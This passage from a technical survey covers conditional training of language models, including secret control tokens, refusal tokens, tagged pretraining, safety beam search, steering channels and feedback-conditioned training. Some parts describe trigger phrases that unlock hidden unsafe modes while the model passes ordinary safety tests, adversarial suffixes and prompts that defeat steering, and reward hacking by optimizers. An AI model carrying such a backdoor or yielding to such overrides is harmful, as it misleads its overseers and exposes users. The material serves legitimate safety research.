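The defence for fine-tuning services requires a secret prompt. A customer who guessed the prompt could put it in front of harmful examples and teach the model to associate it with unsafe answers. The random prompt also worked better than two meaningful prompts, with which the model answered 7.64% and 7.27% of harmful questions. Random strings brought no clear benefit in the math experiments, where nobody was trying to guess them.

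Si and colleagues also keep their tokens secret from users by having the server insert them into the system prompt. If each of the eight characters can be a lowercase letter or a digit, there are about 2.8 trillion possible strings, so guessing the unfiltered token is impractical. The random-token test supports that conclusion to some extent, but it doesn't cover a user who has obtained the real token from a leak or an employee.

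An instruction in ordinary language offers no such protection, because a user can write the opposite one. Zhang and colleagues tried four prompts that told ChatGPT to put the user's questions first, and the attack success rate rose from 3.6% to 7.8%. They tested only the version without training. The trained models had been trained to follow a helpfulness-first instruction, which could make them more vulnerable to a user who writes something similar. Later experiments on other unwanted behaviours found that prompts resembling the training instruction can bring the behaviour back.

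Another option is to control who may set the instruction. *Controllable Safety Alignment*, by a different Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), trains a model to follow safety rules written in plain language. A game company, for example, might allow fight scenes but forbid severed limbs. The model's provider reviews each set of rules and gives the company access to a version with those rules fixed. End users can't reach the adjustable model directly. Security then depends on the provider's review and on the model resisting users who try to override the rules. Secrecy alone wouldn't ensure that resistance either.

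### Leaving harmless requests unchanged

In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid training on unsafe answers. Their method adds restrictions to a model that is already reasonably safe, such as making a children's service refuse questions about alcohol or betting. They keep all the model's parameters fixed and train only a few control tokens for each topic. These tokens are lists of numbers that the model processes as if they were words, and training adjusts the numbers directly.

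With a topic's tokens in the prompt, the model learns to refuse requests on that topic. For all other requests, training compares the model's predictions with and without the control tokens. The loss includes a penalty for any difference between them:

penalty = Σ p_without · log(p_without / p_with)

The sum runs over every possible next token, and the penalty is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In goal prioritization, the model learns one particular answer to a harmless request under either instruction. The penalty in MOSAIC is more precise because it also preserves the probabilities of all the tokens the answer could have used.

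The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with one and four restricted topics. "Refused" is the percentage of restricted requests that the model refused, and "needless" is the percentage of other requests that it refused by mistake. ORPO is a method that trains on preferred and rejected responses.

| Method | One topic: refused | One topic: needless | Four topics: refused | Four topics: needless |
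|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written in the prompt | 76.7 | 10.2 | 44.5 | 13.9 |
| ORPO | 79.8 | 29.1 | 76.4 | 28.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.4 | 7.3 | 98.9 | 6.1 |
| MOSAIC, five tokens per topic | 99.8 | 4.3 | 100.0 | 1.8 |

MOSAIC improves on supervised fine-tuning almost entirely by refusing fewer requests needlessly. With only two tokens per topic, the needless refusal rate was 7.1% for one topic, about the same as for supervised fine-tuning. Training the tokens for several topics together also mattered. When Peng and colleagues trained them separately and then combined them, one set tended to dominate, and the model failed to refuse many of the requests it should have. The tests used 600 requests and no model larger than 8 billion parameters, so the exact rates may differ in a large public service.

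Because the model itself never changes, removing the tokens restores its original behaviour exactly. This introduces no new unsafe behaviour, but the original model answers the restricted questions, since Peng and colleagues chose requests that ordinary models don't refuse. A children's service that dropped the tokens by mistake would therefore lose its restrictions.

The model can also produce the control token itself. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained models to begin each response with either a "refuse" token or a "respond" token. The developer sets how probable the "refuse" token must be before the model uses it, and can raise this threshold if the model refuses too much. Training on some 10,000 refusals gave a better balance between correct and needless refusals when the data also included about 1,000 harmless requests that resemble ones the model should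 refuse. This method needs no secret instruction, but it depends on the model recognizing a harmful request, which jailbreaks are designed to prevent.

### Keeping an unsafe mode in the model

Training a model on unsafe answers makes it easier for users to get such answers. An ordinary model takes some persuasion to give them, but after this training a short string is enough. One defence of the practice is that the model already had the ability, since Qwen3-8B wrote its own unfiltered training answers when Si and colleagues asked it to.

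Ordinary safety tests may not reveal the unfiltered mode. In one experiment in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), a model trained to be unsafe only after a trigger phrase looked about as safe as the original until the phrase appeared. Someone who doesn't know how a model was trained therefore can't rule out a hidden mode from a good test score. Si and colleagues reply that their tokens are explicit controls for secure settings where every use can be audited. They still decided not to publish the model that contains the unfiltered mode.

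They released a variant that keeps the constructive and refusal behaviours but replaces the unfiltered one with a mode for general assistance. In constructive mode, 96.7% of its responses were safe, compared with 97.4% for the unreleased model. The two models also differ in other ways, but the small gap is consistent with goal prioritization, where unsafe answers had an effect of one to two points. On this evidence, a developer who only wants safer responses loses little safety by leaving unsafe answers out of training.

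Even without the unfiltered mode, only 62.4% of the variant's responses were safe in the general assistance mode, compared with 70.8% for Qwen3-8B before this training. A company that chose this mode for its better answers to ordinary questions would also get fewer safe responses to harmful requests.

Si, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Alignment*, concluded that one mode for a whole service is too coarse. A medical chatbot, for example, should discuss how morphine works but refuse to explain how to make a weapon. Their newer model first checks each request against a fixed list of severe risks, for which it may only refuse or redirect the user. For other risks, it follows the company's own rules on whether to answer. They call the fixed list "non-overridable", but the model learned it through ordinary fine-tuning, which does not guarantee that the model will always follow it.

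The newer model writes down the type of risk and the action it will take before it responds. Without this step, its share of safe responses fell from 95.9% to 92.7%, and its score for following companies' rules on unfamiliar risks fell from 0.557 to 0.234. As in goal prioritization, the instruction worked much better when the model first wrote out how it applied to the request.

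## Marking good and bad text during pretraining

Conditional fine-tuning starts from a model that has learned from a vast amount of unlabelled text, including insults, strangers' phone numbers and badly written code. Developers can also add tags during pretraining, as CTRL's did with its control codes. The model then sees nearly all bad text with a label from the start. Korbak and colleagues tried this with small models and reduced toxic text more than tenfold. Later experiments with larger models also showed large effects, though part of the improvement came from other changes to the training data.

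### A token before every sentence

The 2023 study had three separate aims, each with its own automatic scorer:

| Aim | What the scorer measured | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Inoffensive text | Estimated probability that the text is toxic | Sentence |
| No personal data | Names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar items per character | Sentence |
| Tidy Python code | Violations of PEP 8, Python's style guide, per character | Line |

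A program compares each score with a threshold and puts a good or bad control token in front of the sentence or line. For personal data and code, the threshold was zero, so a single detected item or violation was enough for a bad token. For toxicity, a sentence got the good token only if its estimated probability of being toxic was below about 0.06%, which was true of about 5% of sentences. By the reweighting formula, a label that applies to one sentence in twenty can multiply a sentence's probability by up to 20.

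Earlier systems usually put one code at the start of each document. Tagging each sentence or line worked much better, presumably because a mostly clean web page can still contain an insult.

In conditional fine-tuning, the loss usually skips the instruction. Here it includes the control tokens, so the model also learns to predict whether the next sentence will be good or bad. After a rude sentence, it may well predict a bad token and then write another rude sentence. To prevent this, Korbak and colleagues start each text with the good token and set the probability of the bad token to zero. For toxicity and personal data, they also block further good tokens, so only the one at the start steers the text. For code, the model may write a good token before each new line, and a program deletes these tokens afterwards.

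The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens, both very small numbers by current standards. The training data was either general text from the Pile or Python files from GitHub.

### Results against filtering and other methods

Ordinary pretraining corresponds to untagged mixing, and filtering corresponds to good-only training. Filtering dropped documents with poor average scores and repeated the rest until the model had seen the same number of tokens. The other methods were unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of bad text, and two kinds of offline reinforcement learning, which give better text more weight in the loss.

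After ordinary pretraining, the average toxicity score of generated text was 0.0141. With the good token it was 0.0011, and it was still falling when training ended. The control tokens also gave the best score for personal data. Filtering did best on code style and came first or second throughout. Unlikelihood training worked well only against toxicity, and the two reinforcement learning methods improved little on ordinary pretraining. The same scorers labelled the training text and evaluated the output, so a model could have learned to avoid only what the scorers detect.

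In a harder test, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, wrote prompts meant to provoke bad output and used the most successful ones as examples for the next round. After ten rounds, the tagged models still scored up to ten times better than ordinary ones on toxicity and personal data. But every method's scores kept getting worse each round, without levelling off.

The published examples of the most effective prompts are more mixed than the averages. The worst prompt for toxicity averaged 0.96 against the ordinary model and 0.16 against the tagged one. For personal data, however, the worst prompt against the tagged model, a list of five email addresses, scored 0.058, while the worst one shown for the ordinary model scored 0.036. A few examples can't overturn the averages, but they suggest that a prompt's text can outweigh a good token in front of it.

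### What the tokens cost

One measure of capability was how closely a model's predictions matched those of GPT-3, a far larger model, on text that GPT-3 had written. By this measure, conditional pretraining gave the best overall trade-off between good behaviour and capability. Filtering reduced capability more than any other method for personal data and code.

The difference was smaller on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that required further training on each task:

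| Pretraining | Toxicity models | Personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Control tokens | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |

An untrained network scored 53.4. The gaps between the first three rows are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so neither the control tokens nor filtering hurt performance much here. On HumanEval, a test of writing working programs, every method fell further behind ordinary pretraining. Filtering caught up when each model had 100 attempts per problem, while the control tokens did no better than filtering and sometimes worse. The tagged models also produced slightly less varied text.

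### Tags from the start or only at the end

To compare early and late tagging, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models halfway or nine-tenths of the way through pretraining and used control tokens for the rest of the training. Neither schedule matched tagging from the start on any of the three tasks. On personal data, where lower is better, the score was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags in the second half and 0.0023 with tags in the last tenth. It took ten rounds of hostile prompts to make the model tagged from the start score as badly as the late-tagged model did after one.

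The researchers conclude that learning good behaviour from the start works better than learning bad behaviour and then unlearning it. That may be right, but models that get tags late also see fewer tagged examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of having more of them. Introducing two new tokens also made the late-tagged models worse for about 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter run. The gap between the two approaches would be larger in practice, because fine-tuning usually uses far less than a tenth of the training budget.

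### Forcing the instruction does most of the work

None of these comparisons tested a tagged model without its good token, but Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) did in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, using models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They divided the corpus into passages of 2,000 tokens, scored each with the Perspective API classifier and added plain-language instructions such as "This is a non-toxic post." They labeled 90% of the most toxic passages as toxic and 90% of the least toxic third as non-toxic. About 65% of all passages had no instruction.

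The models then continued about 100,000 prompts 25 times each. The table shows how much each method reduced the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, compared with ordinary pretraining:

| Pretraining | Instruction at use | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | None | 17% |
| Tagged | None | About 7% |
| Tagged | Non-toxic | 61% |

Without the instruction, the tagged models were more toxic than the filtered ones. Nearly all of the benefit came from adding the instruction, whereas in the math experiments most of the gain came from the extra data. At 8.3 billion parameters, toxicity fell by 69.5% in the tagged model with the instruction and by 19.6% in the filtered model. Accuracy on five standard language tests hardly changed.

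The comparison disadvantages filtering more than it appears to. The filter replaced only the most toxic 4% of passages and kept everything in the middle, while the non-toxic instruction directed the model toward the cleanest third. A fairer comparison would have used a model trained on that third alone. Stricter filters did help in the smallest model, but the instruction still worked better.

The benefit of labels for general quality also depends on the prompt. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade documents on five levels, using criteria such as expertise and factual accuracy, and put the grade in front of each document. For a model of 7.5 billion parameters trained from scratch, they graded only the math and code documents, about 15% of the data. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 43.1 to 48.7, and its GSM8K math score rose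 from 35.8 to 50.2. When they continued training a partly trained model in this way and then left the grade out of the prompt, the model scored about the same as an ordinary one.

The researchers also added grades during supervised fine-tuning, but the average gains were only 0.8 to 1.7 points. They suggest that fine-tuning data is already so heavily filtered that little difference in quality remains. This fits the reweighting formula, in which the gain from an instruction depends on how much quality varies, since quality varies far more in raw web text than in a curated set of conversations.

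### A warning token for unsafe text only

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) uses a single control token, which warns that the surrounding text may be unsafe. The token is inserted at random positions in each unsafe passage, amounting to 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe text. The researchers also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the safest model. Because no token marks good text, they can't steer the model by supplying one, so they use the warning token to choose between possible continuations.

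Their method, Safe Beam Search, builds on beam search, which extends several partial responses, or beams, at once and keeps the most probable:

1. Extend each partial response with several likely next tokens.
2. For every extended version, compute the probability that the warning token would come next.
3. Discard the half with the highest warning probabilities.
4. From the remaining half, keep the versions the model finds most probable, and repeat.

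This works because the warning follows a known pattern. If it fills 5% of the positions in unsafe text and none in safe text, a model that has learned the pattern exactly will predict

p(warning next | text so far) = 0.05 · p(unsafe | text so far)

A continuation with an 80% chance of being unsafe then has a warning probability of 4%, and one with a 10% chance has 0.5%. The model acts as its own safety classifier, though this requires an extra prediction for each candidate. Because the search only ranks the candidates, it discards half of them even if all are harmless and keeps some even if all are harmful.

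### How much the warning token contributes

The full recipe includes much more than the token. Two classifiers scored web text for harm on a scale from 0 to 5. A language model rewrote moderately unsafe passages to add context about their dangers, and turned the worst ones into moral lessons and conversations in which an assistant refuses. The trained models had 1.7 billion parameters.

After pretraining alone, an ordinary model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model completed 11%. Instruction tuning with refusals then brought every model's rate close to zero. The differences returned after further training on harmless GSM8K math problems, because even ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety training. The next table gives the share of harmful requests each model answered after the GSM8K training. Each row from the third onwards adds to the setup in the row above.

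| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus warning token | About 8% |

The data changes account for 19 points of the total drop of about 30, and the warning token accounts for about 12, the most of any single step. By the paper's own figures, moral education removed only 5 points, although the paper credits it with the largest gain. The last row also appears to include Safe Beam Search, so the 12 points don't show what the token would do with ordinary generation. The paper reports no result for the token without the rewritten text and refusals.

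Maini and colleagues also tried adding the token only during instruction tuning, after ordinary pretraining. That model answered about 30% of harmful requests, almost four times as many as the model with the full recipe. But it apparently also lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Compared with matching models without the token, adding it late lowered the rate by about 9 percentage points, or about a quarter, while adding it early lowered the rate by about 12 points, or more than half.

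The second row of the table seems to contradict the 2023 results, where filtering did well, because the two studies measured different things. A small model that continues text on its own is less likely to write insults if it has rarely seen any. A chatbot has to recognize a harmful request before it can refuse, and Maini and colleagues argue that a model with no exposure to unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

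The data changes did not visibly lower the average score on standard benchmarks, which was 42.8% with ordinary web text and 42.9% with all the changes. This comparison does not include the version with the warning token.

### The best time to start depends on how the model generates text

If early labels are better, starting at the beginning of pretraining should work best. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the same 1.7-billion-parameter design and a budget of 600 billion tokens. Training began with safe text only and added the warning token, rewritten text and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of the budget, or never.

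They generated responses with Safe Beam Search and with ordinary sampling, which drew each token from the ten most likely. They also attacked each model with suffixes that a program had optimized to make the model comply with harmful requests.

| Test | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
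| After harmless math training | About 20% | 0% |
| Optimized suffixes | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Starting early makes sense for Safe Beam Search because it depends on accurate warning probabilities. Sam and colleagues found supporting evidence when they trained a linear classifier to tell safe from unsafe text using only the activity in a model's last layer. The classifier worked best when the interventions had started at 0% of pretraining, especially if they included the warning token.

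The advantage of waiting under ordinary sampling is harder to explain. The researchers hypothesize that a model may need a basic grasp of language before it can learn more than shallow safety rules. The advantage doesn't conflict with the 2023 finding that late tags work worse, because the model in that study spent the early phase learning from unlabelled bad text, while here it learned from safe text. Both results are compatible with keeping unlabelled bad text out of the early phase.

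Starting later also means seeing less of the safety data. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of this data. The error ranges for ordinary sampling come from five rounds of generation. Each pretraining run took about a week on 32 high-end processors, and the paper describes no repeated runs, so the choice between 20% and 60% could depend on chance differences between runs.

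Models pretrained only on safe text were the least safe under ordinary sampling after pretraining, which agrees with the earlier result on filtering. They were also no better on general ability. Their average benchmark accuracy was 36.1%, compared with 37.2% for a start at 0%, and most of that gap came from a trivia test. An early start made models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests under ordinary sampling, but it slightly increased needless refusals with Safe Beam Search.

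### When filtering is the better choice

Tagging unwanted text keeps it in the training data, so the model still learns what it contains. This helps if the model should recognize insults without using them, but is a drawback if it shouldn't have the knowledge at all. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, users can also leave out the good token or replace Safe Beam Search with ordinary sampling.

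Filtering can work well for removing knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects and filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability as much as filtering documents did and harmed other abilities less. The effect grew with model size, and for their largest models, filtering slowed learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have.

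Filtering out whole documents is also practical at scale. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which seeks safeguards that survive tampering with published models, describes a filter that removed 8.42% of the documents in its main pretraining data. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the safety work in that model's pretraining consisted of filtering out sexual content and personal data, among other things, with further safety training afterwards.

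### Moving the tags out of the text

The list of email addresses that defeated the good token illustrates a general weakness. A control token sits in the same stream as the prompt, and later text can outweigh it. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the problem with a hidden property f of the text, such as whether it comes from Wikipedia or Reddit. An ordinary model has to infer f:

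p(next token | text) = Σ_f p(next token | text, f) · p(f | text)

Whoever writes the text can influence the last factor, so a few casual sentences may shift the model towards Reddit. If the developer supplies f directly, that factor disappears. The text still affects the first factor, so supplying f reduces the prompt's influence but doesn't eliminate it.

Their model, Mancelle-3B, receives f through a separate channel. An encoder network reads a list of features describing the next segment of text. A decoder network writes the text and can read the encoder's output, but nothing the decoder reads or writes can change that output. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components, many of which respond to a recognizable topic or style. The researchers started with 65,536 components from Google's Gemma 3, removed those that were unclear,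 too rare or too common, and merged the rest into 844 features.

Each segment has positive tokens for features that are present and negative tokens for features that are absent. Good and bad are thus split into hundreds of separate features, each of which can be marked present, marked absent or left unspecified. The training data also joins segments in ways that make the earlier text less useful for predicting what follows, which encourages the decoder to rely on the features.

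When the model is in use, it predicts the features of its next segment, and the developer blends in the ones they want. In tests, an AI judge rated how strongly a chosen concept appeared in each reply, from 0 to 2. Attackers added text to the request to make the concept disappear while keeping the reply fluent. One attack used a language model to propose and refine the added text, and another used a model trained with reinforcement learning to write it. The comparison model, Pythia, is similar in size but learned to follow concepts only during fine-tuning.

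| Model and source of the concept | Concept score kept after refined prompts | Concepts lost to the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, features from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Mancelle-3B, features from a one-sentence description | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Pythia, instruction in the prompt | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia, feature list in the prompt | 73% | 11 of 33 |

Without an attack, the fine-tuned Pythia with an instruction in its prompt expressed the concepts more strongly than Mancelle-3B. The separate channel mattered mainly during attacks. With only an ordinary request in the prompt, two stronger models, Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, kept 26% and 19% of their scores after the refined prompts.

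Mancelle-3B and Pythia differ in training data and design, so Castillo and colleagues also compared two more similar models trained on the same data, one with the channel (412 million parameters) and one without it (399 million). After attacks, the model with the channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the best method for the other model scored at most 0.83. This is good evidence that the design itself helps. However, an attacker who can write directly into the model's internal activity can still undo much of the steering, and the tests measured whether a topic stayed in a reply, not whether the model refused harmful requests.

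Mancelle-3B also did slightly worse than the fine-tuned Pythia on most benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 35.0% and Pythia scored 38.6%. The researchers attribute this to repetition, since they labelled only 54 billion tokens and trained on them nearly ten times. Labelling enough text for a single pass would have taken about half as much computing power as the pretraining.

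## Replacing the two fixed instructions with written feedback

Mancelle-3B's list of features describes a text in far more detail than a single good or bad label, and a written critique can do the same in ordinary language. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the two fixed instructions with critiques. They point out that "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" could both become a score of 0.8, which hides what was wrong with each response.

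Their model, a feedback-conditional policy, learns to produce a response given the critique that the response received. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, here the language model. When using the trained model, the developer adds wholly positive feedback to the prompt. This did as well as reinforcement learning on math problems, although most of the improvement came from a later stage in which the model kept generating new responses and training on fresh critiques of them.

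### How the training works

The offline stage uses responses from the original model. A critic, which can be a person or another model, comments on each one. Training puts the comment c in front of the prompt x, between two special tokens that mark it as feedback, and the model learns to predict the response y:

loss = − log p(y | x, c)

Training on written feedback is conditional fine-tuning with many instructions instead of two. Chain of Hindsight also varied its wording, but its templates all meant either better or worse. Written comments can be positive, negative or mixed, and nobody has to sort them before training.

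The online stage, which Luo and colleagues call bootstrapping, repeats three steps:

1. Put a positive comment in front of each prompt and generate responses.
2. Have the critic comment on what the model actually wrote.
3. Train the model to produce each response given its new comment, not the positive one used to generate it.

Suppose the prompt contains "correct and clear" and the model writes a tidy solution with an arithmetic error. The critic might call it clear but incorrect, and training then pairs the solution with that comment. The solution becomes an example of a response that gets a mixed comment, while successful attempts strengthen the link between positive comments and good responses.

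### Why this is a form of reward maximization

RLHF usually maximizes a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is typically a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution q is from another, p:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · log [q(y) / p(y)]

MOSAIC's penalty for changing the answers to harmless requests was a KL divergence between next-token distributions, which is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

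Now let p₀(y | x) be the original model, q(y) the model we are looking for, and p(c⁺ | x, y) the chance that the critic gives response y the positive comment c⁺. Take the logarithm of that chance as the reward. The quantity to maximize is

J(q) = Σ q(y) · log p(c⁺ | x, y) − KL(q ‖ p₀)

Writing out the divergence lets us combine everything into one sum:

J(q) = Σ q(y) · log [p₀(y | x) · p(c⁺ | x, y) / q(y)]

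By Bayes' rule, the product p₀(y | x) · p(c⁺ | x, y) equals p(c⁺ | x) · p(y | x, c⁺). Substituting this gives

J(q) = log p(c⁺ | x) − KL(q ‖ p(· | x, c⁺))

Since log p(c⁺ | x) doesn't depend on q, J is highest when the remaining divergence is zero, which means q(y) = p(y | x, c⁺). Fine-tuning on comments approaches this distribution with enough data. The argument also holds for a two-way label, with "good" in place of c⁺.

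Maximizing J directly would require the probability that the critic writes exactly the comment c⁺, which nobody can calculate for a human critic. Fine-tuning instead minimizes the divergence in the opposite order, KL(p(· | x, c) ‖ q), which needs only samples of responses and comments. Both divergences are zero at the same distribution, but if the model can't match it exactly, minimizing one may give a different result from minimizing the other.

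### What a biased critic does to the result

The penalty in J has a fixed weight of 1, which limits how far the offline stage can move the model. The online stage can move it further because each round starts from an already shifted model. Suppose there is only one positive comment and every round reaches its optimum. After n rounds, counting the offline stage as one, the probability of a response is proportional to p₀(y | x) · p(c⁺ | x, y)ⁿ. Reducing the penalty's weight to 1/n in the original problem gives the same solution.

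In the four-answer example from the explanation of Bayes' rule, an accurate critic gives the worst answer, A, a positive comment 10% of the time. A critic biased by A's confident tone might give it one 95% of the time, slightly more often than the best answers get one.

| Training so far | Expected quality, accurate critic | Expected quality, biased critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Offline stage | 0.70 | 0.45 |
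| One online round | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Two online rounds | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Many rounds | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The derivation guarantees that the critic will approve of the answers, not that they will be good. More rounds help only if the critic prefers the right answers, and with a biased critic they slowly make the model worse. Luo and colleagues say their method needs only feedback that is not deceptive, but a sincere critic with a consistent bias has the same effect as a deceptive one.

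### Scores against rejection sampling and reinforcement learning

Luo and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 on math problems from Big-Math and, in a separate experiment, on general reasoning questions from WebInstruct. They prompted GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to write the critiques as overall judgements, without mentioning where the response went wrong. A typical positive comment was "Accurate and clear; concise and coherent reasoning; correct conclusion."

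One baseline was rejection sampling, which here means training only on the correct responses. The other was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GPT-5-nano also supplied the scores for GRPO. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five math benchmarks and three general ones.

| Training | Math | General reasoning |
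|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Good-only | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Written feedback, offline | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Good-only, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Written feedback, offline then online | 38.7 | 47.8 |

In the offline stage, written feedback did slightly worse than training on the correct responses alone. The online stage added 9.9 points on math and 4.3 on general reasoning, which brought the model about level with the better GRPO version on each. The 0.3-point leads mean little, since changes to the batch size and update schedule moved the math average by as much as 3.4 points.

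The experiment doesn't include an online stage with just two labels, so it can't show how much the written comments contributed. Quark came close to PPO on code by sampling repeatedly with five reward tokens. Repeated sampling with only "correct" and "incorrect" might also have come close to PPO here.

This run used some verification, conversion to scores and data filtering, although Luo and colleagues describe the method as working without them. GPT-5-nano judged correctness with access to the reference answer. For the offline stage, the researchers kept only problems with both correct and incorrect responses among eight attempts and picked one of each. They also used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments belonged in the positive pool. The method could work without these aids, but the researchers report no test of that.

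Comments written like an ordinary user's, such as "I'm satisfied with the final result", were less useful than those written like a professional reviewer's. In a smaller configuration, the model scored 32.8% on math with user-style comments and 35.3% with reviewer-style ones, both well above the untrained model's 27.0%. GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds in a single reply, with the reference answer in its prompt, so these simulated users were probably much better informed than real ones. BlenderBot's real users, for example, often disliked good replies.

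Late in training, GPT-5-nano gave the model lower scores than the GRPO-trained model, despite similar accuracy. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model avoids reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving the work. That's plausible, since GRPO optimizes the score directly. But GRPO's extra points may have been deserved, because the scores also covered clarity and rigour.

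### What the model does with different comments

Luo and colleagues compared four kinds of comment on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, apparently with the model from the offline stage:

| Comment in the prompt | Accuracy | Responses with code | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly positive | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 |
| Correct, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 |
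| Wholly negative | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 |

The model learned to tell the comments apart, whereas the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, which had no training on these comments, scored between 76% and 78% under all four. Most of the 51-point gap between positive and negative comments comes from the drop in accuracy under negative ones. The untrained model scored 63.8%, and positive comments raised accuracy by less than five points.

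The table also shows how far a trained model can be from the optimum in the derivation. Three of the four comments call the response correct. If GPT-5-nano judged correctness perfectly from the reference answer, the exact distribution under each of those comments would contain only correct responses. Under these comments, 54% to 69% of the trained model's responses were correct, because it has to generate a response before the result is checked. It can learn what correct solutions tend to look like, but a comment doesn't enable it to solve a problem that is beyond its ability.

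The lower accuracy under "superfluous code" shows that a comment also elicits the traits that usually occur with it. Responses with needless code were probably wrong more often, and the model seems to have learned that association despite the word "correct".

A similar association made the online stage unstable. When positive comments praised a response for being concise, the model wrote short responses, which received more of the same praise from the critic, and training on those comments made the next responses shorter still. Removing comments about length stopped the shortening, and responses then grew steadily longer, as they do with GRPO. The derivation allows for the shortening because the reward is the chance of receiving the whole comment, including any praise for brevity.

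### Hindsight instruction relabeling

The online stage closely resembles an earlier method with two fixed instructions. In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) borrowed the idea from robotics that a robot that misses its target has still shown how to reach the place where it ended up. For a language model, this means rewriting the instruction to fit what the model wrote.

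Their model tries each question under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". If the answer turns out wrong, the program changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem" and leaves the answer alone. The model trains on these relabelled examples, generates new answers and repeats the process. The method also adds a loss term that plain conditional fine-tuning lacks:

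loss for example i = − log [p(yᵢ | xᵢ, cᵢ) / Σₖ p(yᵢ | xₖ, cₖ)]

Here c is the instruction, and the sum is over all the examples in the batch. This makes each answer more likely given its own question and instruction, and less likely given those of the other examples.

On 12 reasoning tasks from BigBench, a large collection of tests for language models, the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 averaged about 27% before training. It reached 35% with PPO, 56% with good-only training on its own correct answers and 68% with relabeling. Nearly three quarters of relabeling's lead over good-only training came from three tasks. In one, the model had to track five objects as people swapped them. The untrained model answered 15.6% of these questions correctly, good-only training left that unchanged, and relabeling raised it to 61.2%. This fits the math experiments with tools, where training on failures helped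 most when successes were scarce.

The comparison has no untagged baseline. Zhang and colleagues also didn't report a run without the extra loss term, so that term may account for some of the method's advantage. The method was sensitive to its settings. Without label smoothing, which stops a model from becoming too certain of its training targets, accuracy on one logic task fell from 91.7% to 23.3%, below the untrained model's 33.3%.

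### ALT: short phrases in place of reward tokens

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) moved from fixed instructions toward written feedback. Its method, ALT, follows Quark's cycle of sampling, grading and fine-tuning but replaces the five reward tokens with phrases, which for toxicity ranged from "Lowest Toxicity" to "Maximum Toxicity".

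The researchers trained GPT-2 Large and scored 25 continuations of each prompt with Perspective API. The most toxic continuation of each prompt scored 0.082 on average for ALT and 0.218 for PPO, so ALT's score was 62% lower. But the PPO figure came from earlier work, and Perspective API had changed since then. When the researchers rescored Quark's model with the newer version, its toxicity dropped from 0.196 to 0.148 with no new training. If PPO's score had dropped by the same proportion, ALT's would still be about 50% lower.

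When GPT-J (6 billion parameters) was trained to summarize Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred ALT's summary to PPO's half of the time. Quark won only 36% of its comparisons with PPO. ALT's summaries were about a third shorter than PPO's, so ALT didn't tie with PPO by writing longer summaries.

ALT matched PPO with roughly 20% of the samples by the paper's count, which includes only prompts (19,000 for ALT and 116,000 for PPO). ALT generated 96 summaries for each prompt and trained on 10 of them, so it generated nearly 2 million summaries over ten rounds. It therefore needs fewer Reddit posts than PPO, but not necessarily less computing power.

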